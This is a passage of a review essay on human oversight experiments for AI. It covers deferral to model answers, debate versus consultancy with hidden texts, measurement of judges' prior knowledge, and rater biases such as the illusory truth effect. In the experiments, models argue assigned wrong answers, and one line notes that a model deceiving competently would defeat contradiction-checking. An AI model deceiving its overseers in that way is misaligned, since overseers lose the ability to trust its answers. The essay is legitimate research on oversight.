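Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deferral in transcripts that Bowman and colleagues gave them from the original trial and from a replication that used a stronger model. On MMLU, participants in the original trial sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong. The difference was bigger in the replication, at 3.61 and 5.80. Accuracy in the original trial was highest when participants did not consult the model. On QuALITY, the averages were almost equal, at 4.53 and 4.54 in the original trial and 4.35 and 4.59 in the replication.

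They conclude that deferral "may explain some of the observed performance gains" on MMLU. They argue that the strategy would have been useless on QuALITY because nobody had time to read the story. If people answer immediately when they know the answer and consult the model only when they don't, short conversations should indeed be associated with correct answers.

But hard questions would produce the same pattern without any deferral, since people discuss them for longer and get them wrong more often. Even on ordinary tests with no AI involved, wrong answers tend to take longer than right ones. *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a study of children's test-taking, describes this tendency as robust and notes that it may arise merely because people make more errors on hard items. According to *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, the tendency appears both in tasks that depend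 on knowledge and in tasks that don't.

*A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* directly supports the difficulty explanation. On multiple-choice questions, people took an average of 9.4 seconds to answer correctly and 10.7 seconds to answer incorrectly. But correct answers were faster only on the easier questions. There was no reliable difference on moderately difficult questions, and wrong answers were slightly faster on the hardest ones.

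The contrast with QuALITY doesn't settle the matter either. A five-minute limit stops people from talking longer about harder questions, so it would weaken the pattern whichever explanation is right. In the QuALITY replication, each extra message was associated with about 13% lower odds of a right answer, close to the 15% in the MMLU replication. The QuALITY figure was not statistically significant, but the number of messages varied much less there, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

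The conversations were also longer than simple deferral would require. A participant would need no messages if they already knew the answer, and only one or two to copy the model's. Participants sent more than four on average even when they were right, so they were doing more than looking up an answer. They may still have deferred in effect, by asking several questions and then accepting whatever the model concluded.

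Because all the MMLU participants worked on the same questions, a better test would compare short and long conversations about the same question, which would hold its difficulty constant. The published analysis pools all the answers instead. The evidence makes deferral plausible on MMLU but doesn't show how much of the gain came from deferral.

### Questions that few people could answer

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions chosen so that prior knowledge would be little help. In Study 1, they recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on surgery and one on the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language that few people have studied.

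For each Lojban question, a program generated a random grammatical sentence, the researchers shuffled its words to make an ungrammatical one, and a parser (software that checks grammar) confirmed which was which. Participants had to pick the grammatical sentence. The sentences were new, so nobody could have memorized the answers, but someone who knew Lojban could still work them out. The law and surgery questions came from published study guides. For these, the researchers relied on most people never having studied the subject, and nothing in the design prevented the model from having seen the questions in training.

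Recchia and colleagues had planned to exclude people with professional experience in law or medicine or any experience with Lojban. They dropped this plan because too few of the people they had screened returned for the study. But they asked every participant for an answer before the conversation with the model, so they could measure knowledge instead of inferring it from participants' backgrounds. The initial score was 55%, slightly but reliably above the 50% expected from guessing.

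Participants then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without searching the web. They knew it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had selected the questions so that the model's own answers were right exactly 75% of the time. The preprint names the model as GPT-4 in some places and GPT-3.5 in others. The version Recchia and colleagues published at AAAI in 2026 lists GPT-3.5 for this study and GPT-4 for the next.

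Participants scored 55% initially and 71% after the conversations, a gain of 16 points. They still did significantly worse than the model, and copying its answer every time would have given them 75%. If the initial score means that they knew about a tenth of the answers, using the model's answer only for the rest would have given them 77.5%. Comparing only their unassisted and assisted scores would have made the result look like a success.

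Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got it right, below the 50% expected by chance. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to see how. Only one person reported having already known the answer. In 20 cases, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's statements or pieced the answer together from information it gave them. The rest included four people who seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant and one who broke the rules by consulting an outside source.

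These 40 cases are the study's best evidence that people can sometimes oversee a model on questions they could not have answered alone. But some people would have picked the right option by luck, and Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent, or on one that deceives competently.

Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Reading the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement in accuracy overall, but participants who went straight into free conversation did significantly worse than the model, while those who read the arguments first did not. The arguments appeared to help when the model was wrong, and people who read them moved less toward its answer. The researchers had not planned that comparison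 in advance, so it needs repeating.

### Checking the model's answer online

Participants in Study 2 had more time and an independent way to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The subjects were again law, surgery and Lojban, but the Lojban questions tested translation instead of grammar. An expert wrote the Lojban questions from scratch. The researchers reworded the others and added irrelevant details so that searching for the text would not turn up the original.

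For each question, participants first estimated which answer was right and then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer.

The list did not help. People who had it scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

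When GPT-4 was wrong, participants were on average more confident in its answer after 20 minutes of checking than before. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so the checking had some value. But many took finding no clear contradiction as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

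Ten more people did the same task with web searches but no AI answer, and they scored 73%. This group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, but its score suggests how much the main groups may have lost. If people can score 73% from their own research, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then relying on their research where it succeeded and on the model elsewhere would give about 86%. The people who saw the model's answer first got 74%. Ideal deferral would probably score below 86%, because the same questions are likely to be hard for both people and the model, but it could still score well above 74%.

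The ten also varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Such differences make it risky to estimate prior knowledge, or any other ability, from a handful of participants, as the 2022 experiment had to do. Among the 106, experience in law or medicine did not significantly predict the final scores. But the analysis combined all four subjects, so it could have missed an advantage that lawyers had only on the legal questions.

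### Deferral as a deliberate method

Splitting questions between people and a model can be worthwhile if that is the stated aim. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual direction by giving people the questions on which the AI was least confident. Human raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%, or 80.6% when several raters voted. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

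The gain was only 1.6 points because people outperformed the AI on just 15% of the material, by 11 points. The gain arose because the AI's confidence predicted its errors fairly well and because people had less trouble than the AI with the same sentences. People could search the web, so their lead may not have come from prior knowledge. Like other gains from deferral, this one will disappear if the AI becomes better than the raters even on the questions it finds hardest.

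Jain and colleagues then gave the raters help from the AI on those 280 sentences. When raters saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too heavily, much as in Recchia and colleagues' Study 2. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had found, and leaving the judgment to them, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. As the raters became more practiced, however, the evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pushed them toward an answer made them less accurate.

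## Human judges who may not read the source

Choosing subjects that few people study, as Recchia and colleagues did, makes prior knowledge rare but does not remove it. In the stricter hidden-passage design, researchers ask about a text that the judges have almost certainly never read and do not let them see it. If this works, any accuracy above chance must come from the debaters or from clues in the question.

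### How the design keeps judges ignorant

Michael et al. and Khan et al. took much the same precautions. Both started with QuALITY's old science fiction stories, which few people today have read.

Both teams also limited the questions to QuALITY-HARD, the ones that most readers had missed after 45 seconds with the text. Michael and colleagues dropped any question that, according to readers of the whole story, needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could have settled the debate. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Both teams then reduced the four options to the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting.

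Khan and colleagues point out that, without quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and a judge who can't read the story would have no way to tell. Their software compared each quotation with the text, showing exact matches in green and everything else in yellow. Long quotations would let the judge read the story after all, so Michael and colleagues limited the length of quotations and took a small amount off the judge's score for each extra round. On average, their human debates revealed 3.5% of the story and their human consultancies 5.8%.

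Finally, no judge answered two questions about the same story, because quotations from the first debate could help with the second. This precaution left Khan and colleagues with only 200 usable questions for people, compared with 691 for model judges, which retain nothing from earlier sessions. Every new experiment with the same people also needed new stories.

### Credences near 50%

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the adviser, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, so debate showed an advantage only with skilled human debaters. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the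 consultancy condition only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

Before seeing any arguments, each judge stated how probable they thought each answer was. This credence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%.

This is stronger evidence of ignorance than a chance-level score, because credences show how certain a judge is on each question, whether or not the judge is right. The judge in the earlier example, who knew 30% of the answers and was confidently wrong about another 30%, also scored 50%. But that judge would state a credence near 0% or 100% on 60% of the questions, and the researchers would notice.

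They also limit how much knowledge there could have been. Suppose the judges' credences matched their real chances of being right, and take the highest value in each range. Their accuracy before the debate would then have been at most

0.91 × 55% + 0.06 × 65% + 0.03 × 100% ≈ 57%

A judge could have been sure of the answer in at most 3% of the debates. Assuming that the judge knew the answer in all of those debates lowers the corrected accuracy of debate only from 84% to about 83.5%.

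One weakness is that the judges had little reason to think hard about their first credence, because their score depended only on the final credence and the number of rounds. Someone with a faint memory of a story could simply enter 50%. A judge might also recognize a story only when the first quotation appears, and a question asked before the debate can't detect that.

Judges with no opinion on the answer can still have expectations about how people behave or how stories usually go. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition. Judges keep these intuitions even when they can't read the story. Real overseers will have them too, so an experiment probably shouldn't try to remove them.

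### What a naive score of 60% means

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and consultant, and 21 paid people as judges. They selected the judges for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without looking at their accuracy. On 47 questions, the judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. In some debates the judge could ask questions between rounds, but this made no difference to accuracy.

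If the extra 10 points over chance came entirely from prior knowledge, the judges already knew 20% of the answers (k = 0.2). The correction formula then gives 85% for debate and 72.5% for consultancy. Debate loses 3 points, but its lead over consultancy grows from 10 points to 12.5, so the main result still holds.

Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain why judges beat chance without reading the text. That would require a k of 0.2, meaning that judges remembered the relevant details of one old story in five. More likely, some right answers sounded better than the wrong ones. Pang and colleagues' best model also beat chance without the text, by 18 percentage points on four-option questions.

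Guessing could explain the 60% score of Khan and colleagues' judges, even though judges given similar questions in Michael and colleagues' experiment mostly gave credences of 45% to 55%. People can pick up weak hints without feeling more confident. Khan and colleagues' interface also didn't accept a confidence of 50%, so judges with no idea had to choose a side. The two groups may have been in much the same position.

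The order of the two answers also affected their naive judges more than judges who had read arguments. This suggests that the naive judges often guessed, but people who knew a fifth of the answers would also have guessed on the rest. Asking the judges whether they recognized each story would have tested for prior knowledge more directly.

The 60% is uncertain. The judges had already seen the 47 main questions, so Khan and colleagues measured the naive baseline on 24 others, using 480 judgments. The standard error would be about 2 points if those judgments were independent, but 10 points if the hints in each question led every judge to the same answer, because the 480 judgments would then carry only as much information as 24. The true figure for questions of this kind could therefore be close to 50%, or well above 60%.

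### When judges could look at the story

An earlier experiment with QuALITY stories found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired professional writers to add a rebuttal to each argument in an existing set. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both with supporting quotations. Sixteen judges then chose an answer or abstained.

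Reading the arguments had no significant effect on judges' accuracy. Judges who read the first arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and judges who didn't were right 74.8%. After the rebuttals, the figures were 72.2% and 74.8%. There was still no significant effect when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure. Earlier work had found the same with a single argument for each side.

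The judges in this experiment had access to the story and up to five minutes for each judgment. Those in the comparison condition also saw the quotations that the writers had picked for both sides, but not the arguments. Leaving out abstentions, they were right 81% of the time, which converts to a k of 0.63 on two-option questions. Hardly any of this would be prior knowledge, but it affects the comparison in the same way. If arguments had raised accuracy by 20 points on the questions that judges couldn't otherwise answer, the overall gain would have been only about 7 points.

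The judges also couldn't question the writers. This is unlikely to explain the null result, since Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well with and without questions. Poor writing could also explain the result, although Parrish and colleagues gave a sample of the arguments an average rating of more than 7 out of 10.

The null result and the positive ones may be compatible, because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the quotations. In the hidden-passage experiments, the arguments and quotations came together, and the naive judges had neither. Much of the rise from 60% to 88% could therefore come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues' model judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. But quotations can't fully explain debate's lead over consultancy. Michael and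 colleagues' human consultants quoted more of the story per round than their debaters did, yet the consultants' judges made more mistakes. It seems to matter that in a debate an opponent can choose quotations too.

### Asking what judges believe first

Researchers can measure prior knowledge instead of preventing it, by asking the same judge the same question before and after the debate. This avoids the main weakness of Khan and colleagues' baseline, which was measured on different questions. It also allows experiments on subjects that judges have already heard of and have opinions about.

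Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
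|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, are the differences between the final scores for debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The 4.7-point difference for skeptical judges was not statistically significant.

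The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general view of COVID-19 did little to predict whether they could judge a specific claim. Each judge also assessed several claims, averaging 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, and could have carried facts from one to the next. The hidden-passage design prevents this with a rule of one question per story, but that rule has no obvious equivalent when every question is about the same disease.

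Carro and colleagues prevented it by giving each person only one debate or consultancy. They analyzed answers from 507 people across five conditions. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement about, for example, whether humans have ever built supersonic aircraft. Then they chose between two specific statements on the same topic and rated their confidence. The researchers randomly dropped some responses where one general belief was too common, so that about half of the judges started from the false one. In the main debate condition, 47 judges started from the true belief and 45 from the false one. Consultancy was less balanced, with 48 and 32.

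Debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Judges who started with the false general belief gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% for those with the true belief. After consultancy, judges' average confidence rose by 16 points even though they were no more accurate.

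The debate group's unusually low start makes the size of its gain uncertain. If the groups were otherwise alike, comparing only the final scores gives debate a lead of 9 points, which is not statistically significant. Comparing the changes from first to final score gives 19 points, but this counts any recovery from an unlucky start as an effect of debate. The best estimate lies between the two. A group that answered twice with nothing in between would have shown how much recovery to expect, but the study had no such group.

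Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. They started near 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. These results suggest that debate probably helped, but by less than the 16 points in the main condition.

### Debate mostly protected correct answers

Because each judge gave two answers, we can count how many right answers the judges kept and how many wrong ones they changed. The table shows these results, calculated from the published figures for Carro and colleagues' judges and for the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

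| Subject and protocol | Right at first, still right | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Science topics, debate | 89% | 35% |
| Science topics, consultancy | 56% | 41% |
| COVID-19, debate | 87% | 43% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 64% | 42% |

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges' mistakes. Its advantage was that judges who were already right usually stayed right. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can talk a judge out of the right one, whereas in a debate someone defends the right answer. Rahman and colleagues' skeptical judges are an exception, because their answers changed in similar ways under both protocols.

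Prior knowledge could exaggerate debate's advantage as well as hide it. In the earlier arithmetic, people were assumed to keep the answers they know under any protocol, so knowledge narrows the difference between two protocols. Here, judges gave up far more right answers under consultancy than under debate, so debate's lead would grow if more of them started out right.

Confidence ratings help to distinguish right answers that judges knew from those they guessed. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges abandoned 41% of the right answers they had given with low confidence and 27% of those they had given with high confidence. So knowledge, or at least a feeling of knowledge, made judges somewhat less likely to abandon a right answer. In debates, they abandoned only 12% to 13% of right answers at either confidence level.

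### What is lost by asking first

Stating a belief might also anchor judges, leading them to defend it and give too little weight to arguments against it. This would make every protocol look less effective than it is, because mistaken judges would be harder to correct. It could also help explain why so many judges who began with the right answer kept it after the debates.

Neither experiment can measure how answering first affected the judges, because every judge did so. Judges were not fully committed to their first answers, since 42.5% switched sides in Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition and 25% did in debate.

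In another of Carro and colleagues' conditions, judges gave an opinion on one statement, read a debate about it, and then answered a new question on the same general topic. They hadn't committed to an answer on the new question, and they got 58.4% right, almost the same as the 57.6% in the main condition. This hints that anchoring is not a large problem, since judges who hadn't committed might be expected to do better if it were. But the debate they read was about something slightly different, which could have cancelled out the benefit, and the uncertainty is large, at about 14 points either way. Asking only a random half of the judges for their beliefs beforehand, and then comparing the two halves' final answers, would be a much better test.

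Michael and colleagues also asked judges for a probability first, but anchoring is less of a concern in the hidden-passage design because a judge who has said "50%" has no position to defend.

A judge's first answer can also fail to reveal knowledge that matters later in the debate. One of Carro and colleagues' debates was about whether a US ban in the 1970s had held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. One debater mentioned the Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had first chosen the wrong answer but remembered the Concorde could then settle the question immediately. The experiment would reasonably count this as a correction by debate, but it would have depended on something the judge already knew. A judge who had never heard of the Concorde would have had only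 two conflicting assertions and no verified quotations.

### What is lost by hiding the text

The hidden-passage design controls knowledge much better, but the debaters' only advantage is access to a text, and the judge could have answered the question after half an hour of reading. Future AI systems may reason better than their overseers, or draw on knowledge that no short quotation can prove. Khan and colleagues name both as limitations of their experiment. Michael and colleagues add that they didn't test judges with strong views, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions.

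Carro and colleagues argue that a better test would let the debaters be more capable in several ways at once. Their design comes closer, because Claude Opus 4.5 knew far more about the topics than the judges and may also have been better at arguing. The tradeoff was that they had less control over what the judges knew, and the questions were simple enough that about half the judges were right before the debate.

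Judges' final accuracy was much higher on hidden stories (84% and 88%) than on COVID-19 claims (70%) or unfamiliar science (58%). One possible reason is that debate works better when it gives judges information they lack than when it has to change their minds. Carro and colleagues propose this to explain why their model judges gained less than Khan and colleagues' did. But the experiments also differed in other ways that could matter as much. The judges of the hidden stories had weeks of practice and could trust the quotations, while each of Carro and colleagues' paid online participants saw a single debate. Nobody has yet run the same debates, with the same quotations, on both judges who start with no opinion and judges who start with a wrong one.

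## How familiarity changes a human rater's judgment

Prior knowledge can change a rating even when it doesn't supply the answer. For example, a rater may believe a claim because it sounds familiar, or prefer an answer that resembles one they have already read. Psychologists, test designers and search engine researchers have measured such effects for decades, though mostly on material written by people.

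### Reading tests without the reading

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave undergraduates SAT reading questions without the accompanying passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the test largely measured something other than reading comprehension.

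Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, and Katz's group answered them in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. The correlation with verbal scores doesn't settle the argument, because people who read well may also be good at guessing what was in a passage they haven't seen.

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) repeated the test on a revised SAT before it came into use. They gave the new questions without passages to 350 high school juniors and compared the results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the new test in trials. Education Week (1994) reported that the juniors beat chance but did worse than students who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60% of the new test's questions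 to be flawed.

Questions in hidden-passage experiments seem to depend on the text more than SAT questions do. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% without the story, and readers of the whole story scored 89%. That average gap of 29 points was on two-option questions, which leave less room for a gap than the SAT's five options. SAT passages are often about real subjects, so general knowledge helps. Several questions usually share a passage, so one question can give away part of the answer to another. Asking only one question per story, about invented characters, should remove most of both advantages.

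Two groups of judges who have never heard of a story can still have different naive baselines if they differ in verbal ability, which is linked to skill at inferring the answer from the options. An experimenter who recruits debate-team members as judges therefore can't use a baseline measured on ordinary online workers, even if nobody in either group has read the story.

### Statements people have met before

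People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements and rate how interesting each one is. Later they rate how true those statements are, along with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects, it found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones.

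In 2015, Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants already knew about the subject. They explained this with a model in which familiarity comes first, so a person may call a statement true because it feels familiar, without consulting what they know.

This conflicts with the formula A = k + (1 − k)u, which assumes that a rater who knows an answer always gives it. Suppose a rater faces a false statement. Let k be the chance that they retrieve the knowledge needed to reject it, and f the chance that they would accept it because it feels familiar. If neither happens, they toss a coin. The chance that they wrongly call the statement true is

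knowledge first: (1 − k)(f + (1 − f)/2)

familiarity first: f + (1 − f)(1 − k)/2

With k = 0.9 and no familiarity (f = 0), both formulas give an error rate of 5%. If f rises to 0.1, the error rate is 5.5% when knowledge comes first and 14.5% when familiarity comes first. In the second case, familiarity can cause errors on some of the questions an experimenter counts as "known."

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the familiarity-first account. The paper points out that the knowledge-first model Fazio and colleagues tested was badly specified, because different settings produced identical predictions. A repaired version explained seven existing datasets about as well as the familiarity-first model did.

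A new experiment with 198 people added implausible falsehoods that almost anyone would know to reject. Repetition still made these seem slightly truer, but the effect was less than half as large as for true statements, and only the knowledge-first model fitted the results. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. A helpful hint greatly improved their accuracy but did not reliably shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though not well. Firm knowledge therefore seems to give considerable but incomplete protection against the effect of repetition.

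The effect could lead a rater who once skimmed an article about a book to find a summary's claims plausible without remembering whether they are right. It could also arise when a consultant repeats the same false claim in every message. Rewording the claim probably doesn't weaken the effect, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word and statements that kept only the meaning. Debate may be less vulnerable than consultancy because each side can repeat its own answer. However, most of the experiments used trivia statements that nobody argued for or against, so 0.37 is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a debate.

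Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it appears to reduce the effect. In studies that did this, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations and not reliably different from zero, compared with 0.42 when people first did an unrelated task. This supports asking judges for an answer before a debate, as Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues did. But Ye and colleagues note that the protection seems to fade after about two days, and some oversight experiments run for weeks. Warning people that some statements were false made no reliable difference.

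Repetition can also distort what raters report about their own knowledge. According to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*, a study in the journal *Cognition* found that people who see a statement repeatedly come to believe they knew it all along. Raters asked about their prior knowledge after a debate may therefore overstate it, mistaking what a debater told them for something they already knew. Asking them before they see any arguments is safer.

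### Topic authors, experts and outsiders

Search-engine researchers depend on human raters, called assessors, to decide which documents are relevant to a query. They store these decisions in a test collection and use it to score search systems for years. If decisions by assessors with different backgrounds would have led to a different ranking of the systems, all those scores are in doubt.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of assessor. "Gold" assessors were task experts who had written the search topic, "silver" assessors were task experts who had not written it, and "bronze" assessors were neither task experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, and changing the assessors produced small but consistent changes in the search systems' scores and rankings. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze assessors may not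 adequately replace gold or silver ones.

Other research is more reassuring about rankings. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) had two new annotators re-judge every topic in a widely used test collection, TREC DL'19. The annotators often disagreed, but the systems stayed in much the same order. This can happen because a strict annotator lowers every system's score, and the order changes only if some systems lose more than others. The same reasoning applies to an oversight experiment that compares two protocols, but not to one that reports a single accuracy figure.

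The ranking becomes less trustworthy near the top. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* also scored the human annotators as if they were search systems, and the collection could not meaningfully distinguish them from the best real systems. The paper puts the practical ceiling for scores at about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that scores higher may just be better at matching the original assessors' preferences. Human ratings of very capable AI could reach the same limit, where the remaining differences between models depend more on who does the rating than on quality.

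When two assessors disagree, the one who knows the topic better can be wrong. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) judged 10,333 pairs of topics and documents, using search topics they had written themselves. Two outsiders also judged each pair and accepted more documents as relevant. When Sakai and colleagues rechecked documents that they had rejected and outsiders had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant after all.

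They may have been too generous the second time, since they knew that someone else had accepted those documents. Still, the result points to a risk in sandwiching, where experts have the final word. If an expert misses something a non-expert noticed, the experiment records the non-expert's correct judgment as an error. Sakai and colleagues also suggest that an outsider's motivation and training may matter more than not having written the topic.

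Expertise doesn't push ratings in a consistent direction. The topic authors were stricter than outsiders in this collection, but Sakai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the original assessors had marked many documents "relevant" that new assessors considered only marginally relevant. An experimenter therefore can't correct for expertise by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Experts can pass on some of the benefit of their knowledge to outsiders in writing. In a 2008 study that Sakai and colleagues describe, generalists rated search results shallowly and inaccurately, but their ratings improved when experts gave them a short statement of what the searcher wanted. It would be sensible to give similar help to people who rate AI output at work. In Bowman and colleagues' version of sandwiching, however, participants are not allowed to read anything the experts have written, so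 this help would invalidate the test.

Job titles and areas of study are a crude guide to what a person knows about a particular question. In *The relative effects of knowledge, interest and confidence in assessing relevance*, Ruthven, Baillie and Elsweiler (2007) instead used a questionnaire to ask assessors about their knowledge of a search topic, their interest in it, and their confidence in judging it. Measuring these separately is useful because a rater may be interested in a subject and confident about it without knowing much.

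### Judging against a reference

A rater who has seen one good answer may also judge others by how closely they resemble it. This is a particular concern in machine translation, where researchers often give raters a human translation as a reference so that they need not know the original language. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, concluded that the reference strongly biases raters. A correct translation can lose marks for using different words or sentence structure.

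This finding is contested. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, argued that earlier analyses contained errors, and their own experiment with crowd workers found no significant evidence of the bias. Detecting the bias requires giving different raters different good references and checking whether the same machine translation gets different scores. Without that comparison, a high score for output that resembles the reference could reflect either bias or quality, because good translations of the same sentence often resemble each other.

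If the bias is real, it could also affect raters who aren't given a reference. Someone who has read a popular summary of a novel may expect every summary to mention the same events. A model trained on the internet has probably been trained on that summary too, so it would get credit for reproducing the familiar account, while a model that described the book accurately but differently would seem to have missed the point. The rater's knowledge and the model's would both raise the score, and switching to a rater who hadn't read the summary would remove only the rater's contribution. This is an extrapolation from translation, where raters could see the reference rather than relying on memory.

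### Supported by the source, or true?

Experimenters can reduce the influence of raters' knowledge by changing the question. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) asked raters whether a source supported a model's statement, not whether the statement was true. A statement passes if one can correctly introduce it with "according to the source". Raters should therefore reject true claims that the source doesn't contain and accept false ones that repeat the source's mistakes.

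Raters judged each item in two stages. They first saw the model's output without the source and said whether they could understand all of it. If the output was part of a chat, they also saw the earlier messages. Raters who understood the output then saw the source and said whether it supported everything in the output. Even a small change of detail counted as a failure.

Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source during the first stage. A rater who can see the source may naturally use it to work out what a vague sentence means, and not notice that the sentence is vague. A rater who remembers the source could do the same even when the interface hides it, so the first stage works as intended only if raters don't already know the source.

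Nine trained, full-time raters in Hyderabad judged the answers, with five rating each item. On a chat task, they rated 69% to 88% of the understandable answers as fully supported when the models had seen the source document, and 22% to 25% when they hadn't. This shows that ratings fall when a model hasn't seen the source, but not that raters ignored what they already knew, since a model without the document probably also made more false statements.

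The news summaries are better evidence. Raters found that the article fully supported 87% to 99% of the models' understandable summaries, but only 54% of those written by journalists. The journalists' summaries were presumably mostly true, so the raters seem to have been willing to reject true statements that weren't in the article. But the news stories were British, and the raters may not have known whether the extra details were true. If so, they had no prior knowledge to ignore.

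A comparison with experts suggests that raters sometimes fill gaps from memory. Two of the researchers, serving as the experts, re-rated 50 items from each of two tasks and were generally stricter than the regular raters. Most disagreements about support in the chat task involved names. In one example, the answer was that the musician John Mayer had created a charity, but the matching sentence in the source referred to him only as "mayer", and his full name came later. The regular raters accepted the answer, but the experts did not. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that some people may have known enough about Mayer to be sure the passage was about him.

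Raters can't completely exclude outside knowledge from their judgments. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and a claim, based on that source, that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the source doesn't mention that these three films make up the trilogy. A rater who already knows this will probably accept the claim without noticing that anything is missing. Rashkin and colleagues accept that differences in what raters know are to some extent unavoidable.

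So the instruction probably reduces the effect of knowledge without removing it. The remaining error matters most when the model and the rater know the same things. Suppose a summary makes 100 claims. The source supports 90 of them, and the other 10 are true details that the model remembered from elsewhere. A careful rater who knows only the source would put faithfulness at 90%. A rater who recognizes the 10 details as true and marks five of them as supported would put it at 95%. Annotators who have already read the book being summarized are at risk of this error.

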